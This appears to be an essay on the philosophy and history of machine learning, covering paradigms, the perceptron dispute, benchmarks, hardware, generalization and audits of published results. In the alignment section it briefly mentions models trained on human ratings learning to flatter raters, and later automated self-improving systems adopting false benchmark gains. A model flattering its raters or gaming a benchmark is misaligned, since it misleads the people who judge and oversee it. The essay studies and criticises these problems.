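If a paradigm has to include a theory, machine learning hardly has a paradigm. For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) interviewed 45 people from across the history of AI. One of them, the deep learning engineer François Chollet, said, "We don't really have theory." He sees the work as engineering, not science, because researchers build systems and compare them on shared tests.

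Margaret Masterman had answered this objection in 1970, in a paper on paradigms for the volume from the London colloquium. She ran the Cambridge Language Research Unit, which worked on machine translation. She counted twenty-one senses of "paradigm" in *Structure* and sorted them into three groups. A paradigm could be a way of seeing the world, an achievement that a community recognises, or an artefact such as a textbook, an instrument or a worked example. She considered the artefact fundamental, because "only with an artefact can you solve puzzles". Scientists often begin with a trick that works and a hunch that it will work elsewhere, and the theory comes later.

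Benchmarks and architectures play this part in machine learning. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a benchmark consists of a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, for example, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits, and the score is the share of unseen digits that a program gets right. An architecture is a plan for connecting a network's units, such as the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which most large language models use. A student can take a published architecture, change one part, and see whether the score rises, without any theory of why the architecture works. If the score falls, people blame the change rather than neural networks, much as colleagues in Kuhn's account blame the researcher who fails to solve a puzzle.

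Kuhn thought that scientists in mature fields mostly pick their own problems and write for one another. In machine learning, however, government agencies and later companies picked many of the problems.

### The perceptron controversy

In 1958 the US Navy's research office presented the perceptron, a neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, to the press. *The New Yorker* called it the first serious rival to the human brain, and an Oklahoma newspaper reported a "Frankenstein Monster". Rosenblatt's machine had 400 inputs that acted as a crude retina, 512 intermediate units and eight outputs. Training could change only the weights leading to the outputs. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem guaranteed that training would find weights that did a task if such weights existed.

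*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the dispute that followed, partly from interviews with the participants. Rosenblatt's chief opponent was Marvin Minsky, a former classmate at the Bronx High School of Science. Minsky favoured symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He told Olazaran that the neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines". He and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, set out to show what such machines could not do. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the work.

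The basic difficulty is that a single output unit cannot compute some simple functions, such as "exclusive or". Suppose the unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To compute "exclusive or", it must fire when exactly one input is on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t, and their sum must be greater than 2t. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so t cannot be negative, and 2t is at least as large as t. The sum of the weights is therefore greater than t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which it should not do.

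One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends −2 to the output. If the direct weights from the inputs to the output are 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, the output receives 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. Neural network researchers knew this long before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969.

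A perceptron is supposed to combine many pieces of local evidence, so Minsky and Papert also proved theorems in the book about how much of the retina its intermediate units must take input from. To tell whether the number of active points is odd or even, at least one unit must take input from the whole retina. To tell whether the active points form one connected figure, some units must take input from more and more points as the retina grows, and from many hundreds on a 100-by-100 retina. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily by working through the points one at a time.

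These theorems covered machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about machines with more layers, and said that it was important to find out whether they were right. People nevertheless came to cite the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Duhem's problem arises again here, because the theorems showed that single-layer perceptrons could not do certain tasks, but not whether the fault lay in the whole approach or only in the single layer. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block blamed the single layer, which he said perceptron researchers had only ever considered a "temporary handhold". He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, which is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of the brain but a poor one if the aim is a useful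 machine.

Many of the researchers had left before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried for years to train networks with several adjustable layers. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1966 he had moved on to antennas, where his single-layer method worked well, and others applied it to telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had the same trouble at about the same time. It hired one of Minsky's students and began building a robot controlled by symbolic AI.

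Olazaran argues that the "technical superiority" of the winning side in a scientific controversy is a result of its victory and cannot explain it. In a later article, he attributes the accepted verdict on neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, with its control over resources and its authority. But his own interviews suggest a simpler explanation for much of what happened. The people who most wanted multilayer networks to work could not train them, and they said so. Like Kuhn's astrologers, they had failures but no good way to learn from them. The prestige and funding of symbolic AI better explain why so few people returned to the problem during the 1970s.

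The missing method was backpropagation, which became popular after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. A unit with a sharp threshold either fires or doesn't, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output. Backpropagation uses units with a smooth response instead. It applies the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the output, to calculate how each weight affects the error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) dates the first version of the algorithm to 1963, when Widrow's group was still looking for such a method. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement was wrong, although their theorems remain true.

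### Benchmarks that decide what counts as progress

Benchmarks became important after speech recognition research lost most of its funding. The cuts followed a 1969 critique by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson describe how the defence agency DARPA returned to the subject in 1985 with a small budget. Allen Sears, a programme manager there, proposed a competition in which teams would run their programs on recordings they had not used before. The most accurate team would win the grant, but all the teams would have to share their methods.

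In the first contest, in 1987, a system from Carnegie Mellon University used hand-written rules about language, while one from the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences that learns from recordings. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly that year and easily the next, when five more teams took part.

This is a problem for Kuhn's claim that each side in a dispute over paradigms argues from its own standards, because both sides had entered a contest with one scoring rule. Kuhn could answer that the rule, which counted correct words, was not neutral. A linguist interested in how people understand speech could fairly say that the contest had not tested that.

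Benchmarks spread quickly to other problems. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use, and how ranking programs by their scores on such datasets became standard. Even so, several methods coexisted through the 1990s and 2000s, including decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models. Neural networks fell out of favour again, partly because training them took a lot of trial and error.

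Neural networks returned to favour after the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs labelled photographs. The error rate of a network named AlexNet was more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design was close to one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, but it had 60 million weights, compared with about 10,000 in the older network. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* treats 2013 as the first year of a paradigm shift. That year, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference on deep learning.

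Koch and Peterson measured the shift across 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. Papers on deep learning multiplied after 2013, while the number on each rival approach stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson call this a "monoculture" and attribute it partly to benchmarks. If a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning and the reliance on benchmarks reinforced each other, because deep learning is good at raising scores and hard to judge in any other way.

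The word "monoculture" is a little strong for these figures, because work on the other methods held steady while the field grew fast. A count of papers also can't show that the neglected methods would have done better with more attention. The evidence that benchmarks narrowed what researchers value is more convincing. Tables of final scores have largely replaced learning curves, which show how accuracy depends on the amount of training data and so favor methods that need little of it. Drummond was already complaining in 2006, in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, that researchers had lost interest in whether people could understand a program's decisions, at least partly because nobody could measure how understandable they were.

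This preference for prediction seems to be spreading. In *From inference to prediction* (2026), Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski examined 4.9 million publications and found that deep learning began to displace more interpretable methods in the health and social sciences in about 2015.

Koch and Peterson also make the case for convergence. In their account, AI spent its first thirty years divided into schools that could not settle their arguments, and it progressed fastest after it let outsiders set the tasks. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that there was "a lot of stigma around deep learning" before ImageNet. He thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning without benchmarks. Popper would have approved of a field that changed its mind because of a public test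 that the unfashionable method could easily have failed. Drummond agrees that the large early gains in accuracy were real progress, but he objects to the small gains that came later.

Researchers can also overuse a benchmark. Statisticians advise restricting access to test data, because people who repeatedly test against the same data will eventually fit its quirks, but machine learning researchers publish theirs online. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". *Position* (2026), which argues for judging research by its ideas, is more critical. It cites evidence that the winner often depends on the choice of test set, and that chance differences between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. These problems are separate from weak baselines or selective reporting. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture*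 (2026) finds that many of the benchmarks companies now highlight are presented as measures of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and mathematics. It considers them closer to marketing than to measurement, which makes them a likely source of hype.

### Hardware that favours some ideas

AlexNet's designers could train such a large network because they used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

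Neural networks are her main example. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, but the field took at least two more decades to accept deep networks. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor is slow at this because data must pass through a single channel between it and the memory, whereas a GPU does many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 a group at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

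Hooker thinks the same thing could now be happening to other ideas. Capsule networks, an architecture from 2017, were meant to handle rotated objects better. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on newer chips designed for deep learning. A new chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers. This can lock in a paradigm, because each generation of chips makes the dominant method cheaper to use relative to its rivals.

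Hardware explains some periods better than others. Widrow's group in the 1960s lacked a training algorithm, which faster chips would not have supplied. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet also needed ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, which nobody had before 2009. Hooker's software example is also a weak case of a lottery. The programming language LISP suited symbolic AI much better than neural networks, as she notes, but John McCarthy, a leader of symbolic AI, had created it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) observes that Kuhn had already said the reigning paradigm shapes the development of new tools. GPUs are a better example of a lottery, because their makers did not design them with neural networks in mind.

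Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and nobody can say whether capsule networks would have. She also doubted in 2020 that making networks ever larger would keep improving them. Larger models have improved enormously since then, so that doubt now looks mistaken, though the improvement doesn't show what other methods could have done with chips designed for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) is probably right that concentrating on what existing chips do well speeds up progress with one method while delaying others that might be better in the long run.

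### An anomaly: networks that can memorise anything

Deep learning also conflicted with existing theory. A model with too many adjustable numbers can fit the accidents of its training data and then fail on new cases. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik helped found, uses a measure of how flexible a class of models is to limit this risk. Koch and Peterson mention that Vapnik often compared his approach to Popper's. The parallel is close, because a class of models that could fit any labels rules nothing out, so a good fit is no evidence of a real pattern.

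One standard result for two-way classification says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and R measures how well the class can fit labels assigned by coin toss, from 0 for no better than chance to 1 for a perfect fit. If R is 1, the formula gives only an upper bound of 100 per cent on the test error, which is true of any classifier.

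In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested real networks in this way. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned all 50,000 labels. On new photographs it was right about 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network again learned every training label, but it also classified about 86 per cent of new photographs correctly. Neither run used the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. On the much larger ImageNet, a network learned about 95 per cent of the random labels.

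A bound that depends only on what the network could fit has the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain why the actual test errors were about 14 and 90 per cent.

Devansh Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that kernel machines, an older and better understood method, can also fit noisy data perfectly and still do well on new cases, so the puzzle was not peculiar to deep networks. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in 2019 that a family of standard bounds might be unable to explain the results, even when applied only to the networks that training produces. Zhang and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 with the word "still" added to its title.

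Wilson disagreed in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argued that bounds known for decades can accommodate the results if they judge the particular solution that training finds, and not everything the network could have learned. One of them is

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

where P is the weight that the theorist gives this solution before seeing the data. Simple solutions get more weight, and one that takes b bits to describe gets about 2^(−b). Suppose that a network fits all 50,000 photographs and that 5,000 bits are enough to describe what it has learned. With δ at 0.05, its test error is at most 19 per cent. Memorising 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and the bound then exceeds 100 per cent and promises nothing. The same formula therefore treats the two cases differently, as it should.

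The 5,000 bits are an invented figure, and 1.6 million uncompressed weights take up far more space. The argument needs evidence that people can compress trained networks a great deal without making them much less accurate. Wilson and others have found enough compression to get informative bounds for some image classifiers, though the bounds are usually well above the actual error. The experiment refuted the assumption that a model's flexibility alone determines how well it will do on new data. Wilson has a good case that it did not refute statistical learning theory as a whole. But the formula doesn't explain why training so often finds a simple solution when the network could have memorised the data, which was a large part of what surprised people.

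Few engineers waited for theorists to explain the anomaly. In a prize speech at a leading conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that refusing to use a method because nobody understands it yet is like looking for lost keys under the street light when you dropped them somewhere else. The anomaly worried theorists but caused no crisis among practitioners, as one would expect from Masterman's account, because the practitioners' paradigm was a set of architectures and benchmarks that still worked.

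### Whether alignment research has a paradigm

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did so in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide for newcomers. He argued that people in the field don't agree on the right questions or tools, so newcomers have to work out their own view of the problem. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues analysed the field's papers and forum posts and found several subfields growing in parallel, which gives this description some support.

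Others think that at least parts of the field have a paradigm. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued for what he called prosaic alignment, which assumes advanced AI will resemble existing machine learning and studies how to align it using similar methods. In *Mech Interp Is Not Pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argued that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, inherited its basic ideas from neuroscience and earlier neural network research. He also argued that its current difficulties, including those with sparse autoencoders, look more like a crisis in Kuhn's sense than the lack of a paradigm.

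Alignment also has an artefact of the kind Masterman described. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. One program learned to predict their choices, and another learned to behave in ways that the first would rate highly. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip. AI companies later used the same technique to train chatbots, and researchers using it keep finding new puzzles, such as how to stop a model from flattering the people who rate it. Sceptics argue that the technique depends on people recognising good behaviour, which they may be unable to do when a system's work is too complicated for them to judge.

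Alignment fits what Masterman called a "multiple-paradigm" science better than it fits a science with one paradigm or none. In a multiple-paradigm science, each technique supports real progress within its own area, but each area is so much narrower than the whole subject that people keep arguing about fundamentals. Kuhn meant his advice to be patient with anomalies only for mature sciences, so it hardly applies to alignment.

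Some researchers would like benchmarks to do for alignment what DARPA's contests did for speech recognition. Speech recognition had the advantage that anyone could check whether a program had transcribed a word correctly. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with a model's general ability. A leaderboard built on one of those benchmarks would reward researchers for making models more capable, even if the models became no safer.

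## Re-running published machine learning results

A benchmark score can show that one program did better than another without showing why. The new program may contain a good idea, but its makers may also have spent longer tuning it than they spent on the baseline, the existing method they compared it with, or they may have had a lucky run. The claim that a new method is better therefore depends on the auxiliary assumption that its inventors compared it fairly with the old one.

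### How an audit works

Auditors test a set of published claims by running the old and new methods under the same conditions. For both methods, they put the same effort into choosing the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network's weights. They also repeat each run with several random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. If the new method still performs better, that is evidence for it.

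Luck alone can produce an impressive result. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, gave a small language model the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. Over ten seeds it solved 28.7 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Now suppose that a team invents a way of training this model that has no effect at all. It tries five versions, runs each once and reports the best. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the team can expect to report

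28.7 + 1.16 × 4.8 = 34.3 per cent,

an apparent gain of 5.6 points. With ten versions the expected gain is 7.4 points.

Averaging each version over ten seeds would remove most of this effect, because the standard error of the average is 4.8 ÷ √10 = 1.5 points. Averaging would not correct an under-tuned baseline. If the old method could score 34 per cent with a better learning rate, but the team copied a poor one from an earlier paper, the baseline will come out too low on every seed.

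### Reinforcement learning and mathematics

In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a language model for correct answers and adjusts it to produce more of them. After OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did well on mathematics with this technique, many groups reported using it to improve smaller models. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the models these groups had released. They found that the same model's score could change by up to 8 points between computers and by up to 15 points depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words.

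Most models that groups had trained from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 were not convincingly better than the original. The table shows four of them, with margins that are standard errors calculated from the published standard deviations over ten seeds.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | AIME 2025 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7% | | 22.3% | |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 2.6 ± 2.9 | 22.7% | 0.4 ± 2.4 |
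| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 24.0% | 1.7 ± 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 27.0% | 4.7 ± 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 30.3% | 8.0 ± 2.1 |

The gains of 10 to 15 per cent reported for the Open-RS models did not recur. STILL-3 improved on the 2024 problems but hardly at all on the 2025 ones, as would be expected if its developers had fitted their choices to the older test. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider DeepScaleR the only clear success in this group.

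That verdict is slightly too harsh. The auditors point out that the reported gains lie within the range of the original model's individual runs, which is a fair objection to a paper that reported a single run. But an average of ten runs is much more stable than one run, and judged by those averages, FastCuRL probably improved on the original too. The margins still leave out some of the uncertainty, because the auditors did not retrain any model and each test has only 30 problems.

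In 2025, *Spurious Rewards* reported that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points on a set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 28.8 points. The paper put the model's score before training at about 49 per cent, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3 per cent. Measured from that higher score, random rewards gained only about 6 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including this one. They suspect that much of the training in such papers taught models to set out answers in the form the scoring program expected.

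They compared published figures and did not re-run the trained models. A better scoring program might also have raised the scores after training, which would leave the gain as large as before. Their analysis shows that the evidence for these claims was weak, not that the claims were false. *Spurious Rewards* reported that the trick often failed on other families of models, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, relate such conflicting conclusions to how well a model already suits the task.

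Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced another set of gains to two software bugs. The standard procedure is to train a model on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then apply reinforcement learning. Several papers had claimed that mixing the two was better. When a computer lacks the memory to process a whole batch of examples, the training software splits the batch into pieces, calculates how each piece should change the model, and adds up the results. In September 2024, a change to DeepSpeed, a widely used package, introduced an error into one of its memory-saving modes, so that only the first piece had any effect. A second bug, in other packages, gave examples the wrong weight when their lengths differed.

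The mixed methods ran without DeepSpeed, so the larger bug harmed only the baselines. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of supervised fine-tuning from 48.3 to 54.0 per cent. Another team had trained its baseline with a tenth of the learning rate the others used. Its method's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1 when Limozin and colleagues replaced the baseline's settings. With a sound baseline, the standard procedure averaged 57.0 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best of five mixed methods.

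On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the standard procedure won by 22.2 points, but three of the five rival scores came from papers that used a different prompt. One mixed method also kept a small lead on tests outside mathematics. Mixing might still help a model that has already had proper fine-tuning, but none of the papers tested this.

DeepSpeed's maintainers accepted the correction. There is no sign that anyone acted dishonestly, and at least one team had taken its baseline figures from another. Still, several groups worked with a baseline more than five points too low and did not find out why. Inventors of a new method expect the baseline to do worse, so, like Dunbar's molecular biologists, they are unlikely to re-examine a result that fits their expectations.

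### Optimizers, brain recordings and genes

An optimizer is the rule for changing a network's weights at each training step. Most developers of language models use AdamW, although the inventors of rival optimizers have often claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rivals with equal care. In one much-copied recipe for a small model, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of the rivals had claimed. The best rivals were about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. The ranking could also reverse late in training, so a team that compared optimizers early might have chosen the wrong one.

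Audits depend on auxiliary assumptions too. Another group ran a similar comparison at about the same time and ranked the rivals differently. Wen and colleagues think the rankings differ largely because that group processed fewer examples at each step. Both rankings may be right for the conditions each group used.

Several audits from 2026 examine random variation in results. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether pre-training helps networks that interpret recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Pre-training appeared to help in 23 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but the gain was more than twice the standard deviation across random seeds in only five. In one case, pre-training appeared to reduce performance by 0.060 with a single seed but improve it by 0.059 when averaged over five.

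In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model can improve by training on its own answers. As the equivalent of a placebo, they also tested an untrained copy against itself. On 200 problems, the copy seemed to learn six and forget nine, mostly because the computer handled many requests at once, which can change a model's answers slightly. On a harder set, it solved 7 of 25 problems that it had failed 128 times in a row, so by a common measure the unchanged model had acquired new abilities.

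Xu and colleagues pooled many tests of the untrained model to measure this noise. They then found that training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest problems, while three kinds of self-training improved results on none, one or two.

In biology, several groups have built deep networks to predict how switching genes on or off changes the activity of other genes in a cell. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven such models on the effect of changing two genes at once. All seven predicted it less accurately than a baseline that adds together the separate effects of changing each gene. The three researchers had asked the makers of each model to check their code. One team sent a correction, but it made its model's predictions worse, so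 the researchers kept the original version. The dispute is now about how to score the predictions.

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* replies that findings to the contrary come mostly from poor metrics. This is a legitimate defence if its proponents can say in advance which metric suits which use. Otherwise, anyone can rescue a model by searching for a metric on which it beats the baselines. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as undecided.

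Earlier audits had found similar problems. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of those. In 2020 Kevin Musgrave and colleagues examined metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two images are, and found that years of supposed advances had brought little improvement. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) found that Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, could beat the published results of its rival LAMB with proper tuning.

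### Faster solutions to fluid equations

Engineers predict the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change across space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. Many researchers have tried to train neural networks to approximate the answer faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) asked how often these networks were compared fairly with standard solvers.

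They went through the publications of every researcher they knew in the area and every article citing either of two key papers. They read 358 candidates more closely and kept 82 that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard one. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of learned solver already known to be slower than standard solvers on such problems. Of the 82 articles, 76 claimed that the learned solver outperformed the standard one.

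McGreivy and Hakim called a comparison fair only if the two solvers were matched for accuracy or running time and the standard solver was an efficient one. Accuracy matters because a standard solver runs much faster when it can be less precise. On a two-dimensional grid, halving the resolution leaves a quarter of the points and usually allows time steps twice as long, so the solver runs about eight times as fast. Three halvings make it about 500 times as fast. A team that compares its rough answer with a standard solver's precise one can report a large speedup even if the standard solver would be just as fast at the same accuracy.

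By these rules, 60 of the 76 articles (79 per cent) used a weak baseline, two possibly did, and 14 made a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. They also re-ran the main result of ten articles, most of them highly cited, and in seven cases a better standard solver beat the learned one. The most cited article had reported a speedup of up to a thousand times, but the re-run found a speedup of only seven times. The second most cited had reported that its solver was 24 times as fast, but in the re-run it was ten times slower.

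McGreivy and Hakim also looked for missing negative results. In a random sample of abstracts from the field, 232 reported an experimental result. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. They also examined 60 articles on physics-informed networks, whose authors presumably knew that their solvers were slow. Only seven compared their solver's speed with that of a standard solver anywhere, and five did so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles that claimed a faster solver, 61 reported this in the abstract.

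This contrast partly reflects how the samples were chosen, because an article had to compare speeds to be among the 76. The low figure for the slow solvers is better evidence, and it suggests that researchers tend to leave out a comparison they expect to lose. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting but no proof. Their review covers only one area, and only the two of them judged the baselines.

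### The dispute over emergent abilities

Auditors can also re-analyse existing results without rerunning any programs. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger language models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo called such abilities a mirage, arguing that many of the sudden jumps in performance came from the scoring rule.

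Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer to a sum, and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only perfect answers count, its expected score is p^10. The table shows six models of increasing size.

| Digits right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 90.4% |

The first row rises steadily, while the second stays close to zero for three models and then rises sharply. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues made this point by replotting published results with continuous measures, but allowed that some of the jumps could be genuine.

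Anyone who tracked single digits could have predicted the jump. One reply is that users care about the second row, because a sum with a wrong digit is wrong, which is true but doesn't make the jump unpredictable. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a stronger reply from Du and colleagues, who measured models by how well they predict text rather than by their size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only when prediction errors fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores.

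Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested both positions by training small networks from hundreds of seeds. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that did badly. The share that did well rose gradually with network size. A researcher who trained only one network of each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seed. The two clusters also appeared under a continuous score, so the scoring rule had not created them.

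Zhao and colleagues found the same split when they reset the top layer of a small language model 80 times and retrained it for a multiple-choice test. Models in the lower cluster scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the others did at least as well as guessing. The jump was real here, but it came mostly from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question.

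A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still reports conflicting conclusions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone who claims to have found an emergent ability try a continuous score and different prompts, and look for changes inside the network that precede the visible jump. The scoring rule probably explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but it does not explain all of them. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a very large model to see whether chance plays the same part there, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will soon.

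### How hype affects the reading of results

The errors found in these audits mostly favour the new method, although an accidental bug should be as likely to harm the new method as the baseline. A team that expects its method to win will look for a bug if the method does badly, or give up and publish nothing. If the baseline does badly, the team is more likely to accept the result. Published errors can therefore favour the new method even when the mistakes were honest, and the bias is stronger when the team's expectations are higher. McGreivy and Hakim found that articles with weak baselines tended to report larger gains.

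Researchers also decide when to stop. Suppose the team with the useless training method keeps trying new versions, running each once, until one beats the true baseline by five points. Each version has a 15 per cent chance of doing so by luck, so the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 80 per cent. Automated systems that improve themselves have the same problem when they test every change on the same benchmark. In three of the runs that *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) reports, a system that kept whatever scored best adopted 35 changes, six of them false improvements, while a very strict rule adopted only two changes. Over all 30 runs, the average final gain was 2.35 points for the strict rule, 7.04 for the system that kept whatever scored best, and 7.02 for a statistically careful but less strict method, which adopted no false improvements in those three runs.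 Too strict a rule can reduce the gain more than a few mistakes would, much as Popper feared when he allowed scientists some dogmatism.

The wording of papers adds to the effect. Three of the articles on fluid equations used a stronger baseline in the body than in the abstract, which is the part most people read. A paper can also describe a higher score as better "reasoning" when the model has only learned to format its answers correctly.

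Some methodologists argue more broadly that most machine learning experiments are exploratory, although papers present them as confirmatory. In an exploratory study, researchers try many things to find out what might work, whereas in a confirmatory study they test a claim they settled on beforehand. Both can produce the same table of scores, but the table is much weaker evidence if the researchers chose the method, benchmark and settings after seeing some of the results. This criticism seems to fit much of the work above. Exploratory work is useful as long as somebody then tests the finding properly and readers don't assume that this has already happened.

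Peer reviewers could catch many of these problems. But according to McGreivy and Hakim, the field of machine learning rewards new ideas and positive results, so a paper with a weak baseline is more likely to get into a prestigious venue. They want reviewers to reject papers that make unfair comparisons, but not to reject a paper because its method did worse than the baseline in a fair one. They also say that careers in the field depend on presuming that machine learning will be useful to science, which discourages people from reporting that it isn't.

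The evidence that hype causes these errors is still circumstantial. Some of them come from ignorance, since even specialists struggle to tell which solver will be fastest for a given equation. Auditors also have their own incentives, because they tend to choose famous claims and debunking one probably attracts more attention than confirming it.

### Gains that survived

Nearly every audit found something that worked. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, Open Reasoner Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, beat the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model on most of the benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions brought large gains that mostly carried over to new problems. The best new optimizers were still faster than AdamW, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, had already adopted a version of one. Three of the ten learned solvers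 that McGreivy and Hakim re-ran kept some advantage.

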